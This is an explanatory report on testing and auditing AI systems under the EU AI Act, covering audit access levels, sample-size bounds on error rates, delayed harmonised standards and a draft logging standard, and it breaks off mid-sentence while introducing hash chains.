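# Testing methods and software tools for auditing AI systems under current regulation: what exists and what is missing

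## What it means to verify an AI system

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and with recorded evidence. The idea comes from finance, where outside accountants check companies' books. It has spread to AI as governments have begun to write duties for AI into law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires systems in sensitive fields such as hiring to be accurate and robust. Such a duty achieves little until someone chooses a numerical measure of accuracy, applies it to the system, decides whether the result is good enough and keeps evidence that another person can check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that AI auditors mostly lack the established tools, metrics and training that financial auditors have.

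### From legal duty to enforcement

In an invented example, a company develops software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview, and sells it under its own name. The company is the provider, and an employer who uses the software to sort applicants is the deployer. If the law requires such software to be accurate, it takes several steps to get from that requirement to a finding that a regulator could defend in court. The table shows these steps for this example.

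| Link | For the hiring software | If the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Hiring software must be accurate | Nobody has to test anything |
| Measurable requirement | The share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects | Provider and regulator measure different things, and both can claim to be right |
| Test method | Recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the software's output; a tester compares the two | Two testers get two figures for the same software |
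| Pass mark | Below 1% | A result of 3% neither passes nor fails |
| Evidence | The applications, judgements, outputs and software version, all on file | Nobody can repeat the test or tell which version it covered |
| Assessor | A competent person with enough access and no stake in the result | The provider marks its own work |
| Enforcement | A regulator with power to demand the file and order a correction | The provider can keep a failed test to itself |

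Official guidance tends not to set a pass mark. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI, and its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) leaves both the metric and its threshold to human judgement. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) offers a four-stage method for organisations to build tests from their own objectives (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). This flexibility is reasonable because uses of AI differ too much for one threshold. But two providers can follow the same guidance, set different pass marks and both report success, which leaves the regulator with no common scale for comparing them. A pass mark also requires a testable criterion, and NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international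 standard, lists among the field's limits that some requirements are hard to translate into testable criteria.

Performance, robustness and drift recur in these duties. Performance is how well a system achieves its intended purpose, measured by a stated metric on stated data. Robustness is how well that performance holds when inputs or conditions change, for instance when an applicant sends the same CV in two columns instead of one. Drift is change in performance over time because the data, the setting or the model has changed. Hiring software might drift when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, even if the provider has changed nothing.

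Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it was working at a given moment. It has no error rate, but an auditor can test it, for example by picking a job applicant's rejection from eight months ago and asking the employer for the application, the recommendation and the version of the software that made the recommendation.

### Built to specification, or fit for purpose

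Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation confirms that the system meets the requirements of a particular intended use.

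Suppose the provider's specification requires its hiring software to agree with a panel of recruiters on 95% of past applications for office jobs. A tester can verify that. If a hospital then buys the software to hire nurses, the 95% figure is still true but may be worthless to the hospital, which has to validate the software on applications from nurses. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, and that developers seldom know how resellers and customers will use their models. The customer knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The evidence for a single legal duty can therefore be split between two companies.

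### Who audits, and what they examine

Auditors can examine an AI system or the organisation that makes it. In a product test, they feed inputs to the system and measure its outputs. In a process audit, they examine how the organisation works, including who approves a release, how staff document the training data, and what happens after a complaint.

Outsiders can sometimes test a product without the provider's help. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. As Verma and colleagues recount, the journalists found from outcomes alone that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's maker disputed the charge of bias. A process audit needs the organisation's cooperation, and it assesses the organisation's procedures rather than the product. A company with exemplary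 paperwork can still release poor software, and software that passes a test today may fail after the next update if nobody in the company is responsible for retesting it.

Who conducts an audit matters as much as what is audited. In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff know the system and can look at everything, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. In a customer audit, the buyer examines the supplier, usually under a right in the contract. An employer that buys software has good reason to want it to work, but one facing a discrimination claim may want a clean report as much as the provider does. Independent auditors have no stake in the outcome, but they often lack the access they need to assess risk, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of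 the companies that build the most capable models. The paper also notes that company statements benefit from inside access but lack credibility.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
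- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity on each input. The auditor can also train it further as an experiment.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: documentation, source code, training data, details of deployment and the results of internal tests.

The meaning of "white-box access" varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure but typically not the training data, while some writers use the term loosely for all three. An audit report that claims white-box access therefore needs to specify what the auditor saw.

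An auditor needs only black-box access to submit thousands of applications to the hiring software and count its mistakes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum for any audit, because the results come from the actual system rather than a description of it. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they are not enough. An auditor who can only query the system cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and may never find the unusual phrase that triggers a failure. The auditor also cannot check whether the test applications were in the training data, in which case a good score may reflect memory more than skill.

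### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A payroll program follows rules that someone wrote down. Testers can compare each output with the tax tables, and when one is wrong, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. Hiring software that has learned from examples has no such rules, because no document completely defines a qualified applicant. The provider supplies past applications together with recruiters' decisions, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its outputs mostly match those decisions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains that ordinary bug fixing fails for such systems because no single place in the code contains the mistake, and that one wrong answer does not show that the system is defective. A customer may accept one error in 10,000 cases. Testers therefore need to establish the error rate,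 which takes many cases.

Testers cannot try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word applications. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the tests anyone could run.

Systems that use language models often generate text partly at random, so the same application may get a different recommendation on a second run. Zhao (2026) writes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a change of wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same. Providers also retrain and replace their models, and ISO/IEC calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use.

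### How many clean cases a claim needs

Since testers can only sample, the size of the sample limits what they may claim. Go back to the pass mark of 1%, and let *p* be the true error rate: the chance that the software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant picked at random. The software handles one such applicant correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent applicants in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose the tester sees no errors at all. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which so long a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

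(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Testing 300 cases without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the exact figure, 299, for safety tests of AI models. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 cases for a rate below 1 in 1,000, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge an application, 300 applications take 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Medicine has long used this rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug developers to apply it when a trial finds no cases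 of a particular side effect.

One mistake among the 300 applicants raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, and a test plan that tolerates one mistake needs 473 cases to support a claim of "below 1%". The bound is also looser for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants are over 60, finding no mistakes among them supports only a claim of "below about 10%" for that group.

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86%. If the pictures matched the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results to match that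 ratio.

The hiring test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 0.2% of qualified applicants with conventional CVs and 5% of those with career breaks or foreign diplomas. A tester who collects 300 conventional CVs has a better than even chance of seeing no errors and reporting an error rate "below 1%". At an employer where 40% of qualified applicants have career breaks or foreign diplomas, the true rate is about 2%. Zhao calls the missing information the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. Two employers with different applicants can get different error rates from identical software. The profile is in the employer's records, so even an auditor who tests only by query needs some outside-the-box access to know which queries to send.

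Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, seldom match anyone's operational profile. Their designers often pick hard cases to expose weaknesses. Zhao distinguishes finding faults from estimating how often they will cause failures, and cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2. A benchmark score can help an employer choose between two products, but it does not by itself show how often either will fail on that employer's applicants.

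The cases also have to be independent, and the judgements sound. Three hundred CVs made by lightly rewording thirty originals contain much less information than 300 separate ones. If recruiters miss wrongful rejections, they will report no errors even though the software made some. Kaur adds that success must carry over beyond the particular test items, a condition that a provider can defeat by training the model on those items. The 300 error-free cases are also evidence only about the version tested. After an update, the count starts again unless someone can justify applying the old evidence to the new version.

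## The EU AI Act and its unfinished technical standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, the courts and employment, including software that recommends which job applicants to interview.

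The Act deliberately contains few technical details. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in reply to a complaint about the AI standards. This arrangement works only if the standards arrive in time. By late 2026, the Commission had accepted one of the standards it had requested more than three years earlier.

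### What a provider has to show

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act with this year's changes marked. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 12 automatic logs, and Article 13 instructions that help the deployer interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee and override it.

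Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. If the provider declares that the hiring software wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, a tester can check that figure, but the Act sets no threshold for judging whether 3% is appropriate. Article 9 requires the provider to have a pass mark but lets the provider choose it.

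Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and record-keeping, with named people responsible for them.

### What a harmonised standard adds

A provider may demonstrate compliance without any standard, but a harmonised standard makes this much easier. The Commission requests the standard, a European standards organisation drafts it, and the Commission reviews the draft and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. An authority can still challenge the provider, but it must provide evidence of non-compliance.

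The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. Following a standard on logs therefore doesn't help a provider show that its system is accurate enough. Where no standard exists, the provider has to argue from first principles that its system's accuracy is appropriate, and an authority that disagrees has no agreed method to rely on. The Commission can fill a gap by adopting "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

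### Internal control and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. In the procedure called internal control, the provider's own staff check the quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirm that development followed the documented process. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task.

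| Type of system | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Internal control |
| Biometric systems | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products under EU safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements |

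Companies that make hiring software therefore do not have to show their test results to any outsider before the software is used on applicants. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and that may be the first time anyone outside the company reads it.

A notified body has much more access to an AI system than an outsider who can only send queries. Annex VII of the Act gives it access to the training and test data where relevant. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. In Casper and colleagues' terms, a notified body starts with outside-the-box access and can obtain white-box access.

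The missing standards also affect which assessment procedure a provider can use. A biometrics provider cannot yet qualify for internal control by applying standards, because the necessary ones do not exist. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows this for high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering every requirement for the system itself. The one standard that the Commission has cited covers none of these requirements. Until others follow, more companies will need a notified body than the Act's designers expected.

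*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the late designation of notified bodies among the bottlenecks that companies and authorities reported to the Commission. Under the amending regulation, organisations already designated under a product law may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided that the national authority has checked their independence and competence against some of the AI Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. One application can serve both laws where the product law provides for it.

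The temporary power therefore runs out about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. A medical-device assessor that waits until January 2028 to seek designation might not have it by the time manufacturers need its services. The regulation also creates codes for types of AI system and underlying technology, so that each designation shows what the body is competent to assess. These codes should prevent an expert in medical scanners from certifying face recognition, but they also make the total number of notified bodies a poor measure of capacity for any one technology.

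### Three years of missed deadlines

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

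Kilian and co-authors interviewed 23 organisations for a study published in 2025, and many of them feared that the standards would come too late to implement before the rules applied. Smaller companies also struggled to spare staff for the committees that write the standards. The missed deadlines have since confirmed the concern about timing, although companies facing new duties have an obvious reason to ask for more time.

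In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the responsible committee, JTC 21, would finish the six most delayed drafts. If national standards bodies backed a draft in the public enquiry, when they and other interested parties comment on it, the draft could also skip the formal vote that normally follows.

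Under these shortcuts, the wider working groups receive the six drafts "for information and final comments", which gives them less influence than writing the text together. If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If an equality body pointed out that a bias test misses small groups, for example, providers could follow the flawed test for years, with a presumption of conformity, while the committee prepares a correction. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stays open to all, that they consulted organisations representing small businesses and society, and that the measures are temporary. This is a fair defence of the enquiry, but valid objections raised there can still have to wait for the next version.

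The measures also did nothing to change who took part in standard-setting. Three months earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that a few large companies dominated the setting of AI standards. Drawing a small group from the experts already active is unlikely to correct such an imbalance.

### The postponement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply the following August. The European Parliamentary Research Service says the resulting law passed on 29 May 2026, but the law itself (European Parliament and Council, 2026) records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

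The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council cite the late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

Under the Commission's more flexible proposal, Niestadt explains, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and those for products after twelve months, with the two dates above as the latest possible. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to the availability of standards. The technology industry group CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates, while civil society groups opposed reopening the Act at all. The legislators chose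 fixed dates, so companies know when they must comply, but the duties will take effect whether or not the standards explaining how to do so are ready.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years. Providers and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining the model on new job applications counts as a significant design change.

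### Where each standard stands

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Most of the published ones do not support the Act directly; one, for example, sets competence requirements for AI ethicists. The table covers the documents most relevant to the requirements above. No one can rely on a pass mark in an unpublished draft.

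| Requirement | Standard | Status in late 2026 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft; public enquiry from May 2026 | None in force; provider sets its own thresholds |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development | None in force |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; public enquiry from May 2026 | None in force |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development | None in force |
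| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development | None in force |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Now a separate part of the trustworthiness series | In development | None in force; provider declares its own level |
| Robustness (Article 15) | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | Project begun August 2026 | None in force |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft; public enquiry from May 2026 | None in force |
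| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | No; covers the provider's procedures |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development | None in force |

The standards for accuracy and robustness, the two requirements that most need a measurement method, are among the furthest behind. JTC 21 split them into separate parts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness part, although some earlier drafting has probably carried over. That start date is two days after the robustness duty was originally supposed to apply.

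EN 18286 suggests how long the remaining standards may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its public enquiry in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October, so it took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. If the drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 move at the same pace, the Commission could cite them around May 2027, leaving providers about seven months to apply them. For a robustness standard to be cited by December 2027, its enquiry would have to open around December 2026, and even then providers would have no time to prepare. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but critical comments during the enquiry or a Commission objection could add more.

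### A standard for the organisation

EN 18286 is a step forward, but a narrow one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives providers in any sector requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. Smith's explanation of the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, ties it to Article 17 of the Act. The main clauses of the draft that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), begin with identifying the legal requirements that apply and deciding what the management system covers.

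Suppose an auditor applies EN 18286 to the maker of the hiring software and asks whether the company has a written test procedure, whether staff followed it before the last release and whether someone with authority approved the result. The company provides a procedure that allows up to 5% wrongful rejections, a test that found 3% and a signed approval. It has therefore followed its procedure. The auditor has learned that the company tests its software and keeps records, but may never have run the software. Deciding whether the test applicants resembled real ones and whether 5% is tolerable requires evidence about the product and a judgement about its use.

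ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, has the same limit. It describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and certification bodies can audit companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. This should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but they still cover only the management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard. A buyer who sees "certified" in a sales brochure would do well to ask which standard the auditor used and which part of the company the certificate covers.

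For high-risk AI, the Act requires evidence about both the company and the system, but so far European standards support a legal presumption of conformity only for the requirements on the company. Auditing the organisation is still worthwhile, because a company with a working procedure will also test the next update.

### Who writes the standards

If a standard determines which evidence counts, it matters who writes it, but outsiders cannot easily find out who does. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), states that all ongoing standardisation projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

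In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committees' minutes and working documents. The group cited a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that the public is therefore entitled to know who drafts them.

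The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity, which it monitors but does not run. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and advisers. In February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission will assess each finished standard before citing it. But when the campaign group had asked for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the responsible department said it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The Commission can therefore check whether a draft fits the Act, but it is less able to notice that most of the people who wrote it work for companies that will have to follow it.

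The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission holds the standards organisations to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. It also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced the request. The Ombudsman has no power to enforce the request, and the most delayed drafts are already well into the faster procedure.

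### Should the standards contain numbers?

There are good reasons for a general standard to leave out numerical thresholds. The Act covers uses as different as exam scoring, border control and medical diagnosis. Even within hiring, a single number can mislead. Software that recommends every applicant for interview would meet a 1% limit on wrongful rejections but would be useless. A second limit, on unsuitable applicants recommended, would rule that out, but the right balance between the two depends on whether the employer is hiring surgeons or seasonal staff. AI also improves faster than committees can revise standards, so a threshold that is demanding now could soon be too lax. It is also doubtful that a committee of private experts has the mandate to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

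Leaving the number out, however, passes that decision to the provider, whose mandate is even weaker. Two companies might each have hiring software that screens 20,000 qualified applicants a year. If one sets its maximum rate of wrongful rejections at 1% and the other at 5%, and both only just meet their limits, the first wrongly rejects 200 people and the second 1,000. Both can still have faultless quality management and sign a declaration of conformity. An authority that objects to the second company must prove that 5% is not "appropriate", without an official figure to cite. Numerical limits are common elsewhere in product safety. EU toy law, for example, limits how much lead may leach out of a toy, and a harmonised standard describes how to measure it.

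The case against universal thresholds is convincing, but it is weaker against other uses of numbers. A standard can specify how to measure a system's errors without setting how many are acceptable. For hiring software, it could define a wrongful rejection, require test applicants who match the employer's real ones, and make every provider report the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, which would prevent strong claims based on a handful of cases. Employers could compare products, and authorities would learn what good software achieves before deciding what to require of other products. The titles of some projects on the Luxembourg list suggest this approach, since they mention evaluating computer vision and language processing and measuring the performance of classification systems.

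People who know a particular use of AI could set the thresholds for it. The amending regulation requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product safety laws together. A committee on medical devices could set a minimum sensitivity for software that looks for a particular cancer, because it can draw on clinical studies and on doctors' results without the software. No product safety law covers hiring software, so the request does not assign anyone to set a threshold for it.

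## The draft European standard for AI system logs

prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*, is the most concrete European attempt to make traceability testable. Logs raise fewer disputes about thresholds than accuracy does, because an authority can try to reconstruct what a system did on a given day without first deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. The standard's public enquiry opened in May 2026, and DIN, which sells the text from €90.50, still listed it as a draft in November.

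### What the Act requires of logs

A log is a file of records that a system writes automatically as it runs. A guide for companies from Spain's AI supervisor quotes the AI Act's provisions on logs (AESIA, 2025). Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially. It must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in daily use. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify what a record must contain.

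Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. The words "under their control" leave a gap when a cloud company runs the model and keeps the only record of which version produced an output, because neither the provider nor the deployer then has a clear duty to preserve that record.

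### A definition that an auditor can try out

EN 18286, the quality management standard, defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. The draft logging standard, as circulated for comment by CEN and CENELEC, adds a note on what this means for Article 12. A competent authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning from the automatic logs to verify that it was operating as the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose.

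Two auditors who attempt this for the same past decision may disagree, because the account only has to be "sufficient". The wording also appears in a note to a definition rather than among the draft's requirements, so a provider might dispute how binding it is. It concerns whether the system conformed, which doesn't establish that its decision was correct. Credit software can run as sold, for its intended purpose, and still refuse someone who would have repaid the loan.

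### From possible harm to log entries

The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances. Its examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected change that does not occur also counts, such as a loan officer's confirmation that never arrives.

The provider then decides how much traceability the system needs, starting from the hazardous situations identified in its risk management. These are circumstances in which people face a possible source of harm. Harm includes injury and interference with fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A table in the draft links the features of each situation to extra requirements. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

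This rule could extend retention well beyond six months. A credit model might disadvantage one group for two years before anyone has enough refusals to see the pattern. But the provider judges whether the harm is irreversible. A lender may think a late loan offer fully repairs the harm, but a family that lost a house in the meantime would disagree.

DIN's contents list for the draft groups the events to log by their use. Some help people analyse hazardous situations, some indicate a possible substantial modification, and others support monitoring by the provider or the deployer. The provider must keep reassessing which events to log. A guide from the AAI Institute describes one way to choose them: for each risk, ask the developers whether existing logs would capture the events leading up to it, define new events if not, weigh the cost of logging them, and decide how often and in what format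 to record them. AESIA advises companies to include these decisions in their risk documentation, which an auditor can then compare with the log.

Basing the log on known risks keeps it to a manageable size, but the log may then contain no trace of events that nobody foresaw, which are the ones investigators are most likely to need it for.

The draft also covers storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs, and has separate rules for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. For these systems the Act does list minimum log contents: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Normally two people must confirm a match separately. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera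 that runs all afternoon counts as one use, however many faces it compares.

With such a log, an auditor can review the matches and count the false ones. The legal minimum does not include the faces that the system failed to match, so the auditor cannot count the wanted people it missed. Storing every passer-by's face would make that count possible but would seriously harm privacy.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

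The European draft, prEN 18229-1, relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate split in which ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the Act. The draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so anyone who claims to follow the draft will have to comply with at least some of the international standard.

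National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also lists a final draft of the European version. The details below come from the draft that went to the vote, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the final version may differ.

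In the draft standard, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level. Events in normal operation, such as a user's request, a software error or an unusual input, trigger entries. So do human intervention and automated monitoring, for instance when the monitoring detects drift or signs of bias. The provider's technical documentation must justify the choice of events and the precision of the timestamps, and must specify what happens when the log's memory fills up.

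VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that records of an error should include retries, fallbacks and any escalation to a person. It also says that third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. An outside auditor would therefore need these safeguards in place before asking for a log.

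### A disputed credit refusal

In an invented example, a bank refuses someone a €20,000 loan in March. The bank uses scoring software from an outside provider, which sends the applicant's bank statements to a language model hosted by a third company to work out their regular income. In November the applicant complains, and the regulator wants to know whether the software was working as sold. Most of the fields in the table also appear in AESIA's list of common log contents.

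| Field | Entry in the log | What the regulator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 3 March, 10:14; case 5512 | Any way to match the decision with records held elsewhere |
| Input | Bank statements, existing loans, one missed payment | The means to tell a faulty score from faulty data |
| Model version | Scoring model 4.2; name and version of the language model | A comparison with the version placed on the market |
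| Data version | Credit bureau's file of 1 March | Knowledge of what the bureau reported at the time |
| Settings | Refuse below 600; instructions to the language model | The reason why this score led to a refusal |
| Output | Income estimate; score of 587 | A result to compare with a rerun |
| Human action | Loan officer confirmed the refusal at 10:21 | Evidence that a person reviewed the case |

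The regulator first compares the model version with the provider's technical documentation. It then checks whether the loan fits the software's intended purpose. If the provider sells the software for consumer loans and the applicant wanted the money to open a café, the bank used the correct version but outside its intended purpose. Finally, the regulator reruns the software on the stored input. If the score is again 587 but the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, the software ran as sold, and the regulator can trace the mistake to the credit bureau's file.

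All this depends on the records still existing in November. The bank has to keep its logs for as long as financial services law requires. The software provider, which is not a bank, may have deleted its share of the logs in September if it considers six months an appropriate period.

Now suppose the host replaced its language model in June but kept the old name, and the provider logged only the name. In November, a rerun gives a score of 612, enough for approval. The difference could have come from the update, an altered record or a fault in March, and the regulator cannot tell which. The provider could have reduced this risk with a contract that guarantees dated version numbers, notice of changes and access to old versions. But without cryptographic proof, it would still have to trust the host about which model ran.

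The score can also change without any update. Suppose the language model counts a monthly transfer as salary in 80% of runs, which gives a score of 612, and as a gift in the rest, which gives 587. A single rerun that produces 612 would then be weak evidence that something has changed since March. If the regulator repeats the run 20 times, the chance of never seeing 587 is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%, so 20 runs without a 587 would be good evidence of a change. A few scores of 587 among the 20 would make the logged score plausible. They would also show that the applicant lost the loan partly by chance, which nobody could learn from a single log entry.

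Logging the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, can make a run repeatable. But not every host lets customers set a seed, and hardware differences can still change the output.

### How a hash chain exposes alterations

A log is weak evidence if the company under investigation can rewrite it. One common safeguard uses cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also includes the hash of the record before it:

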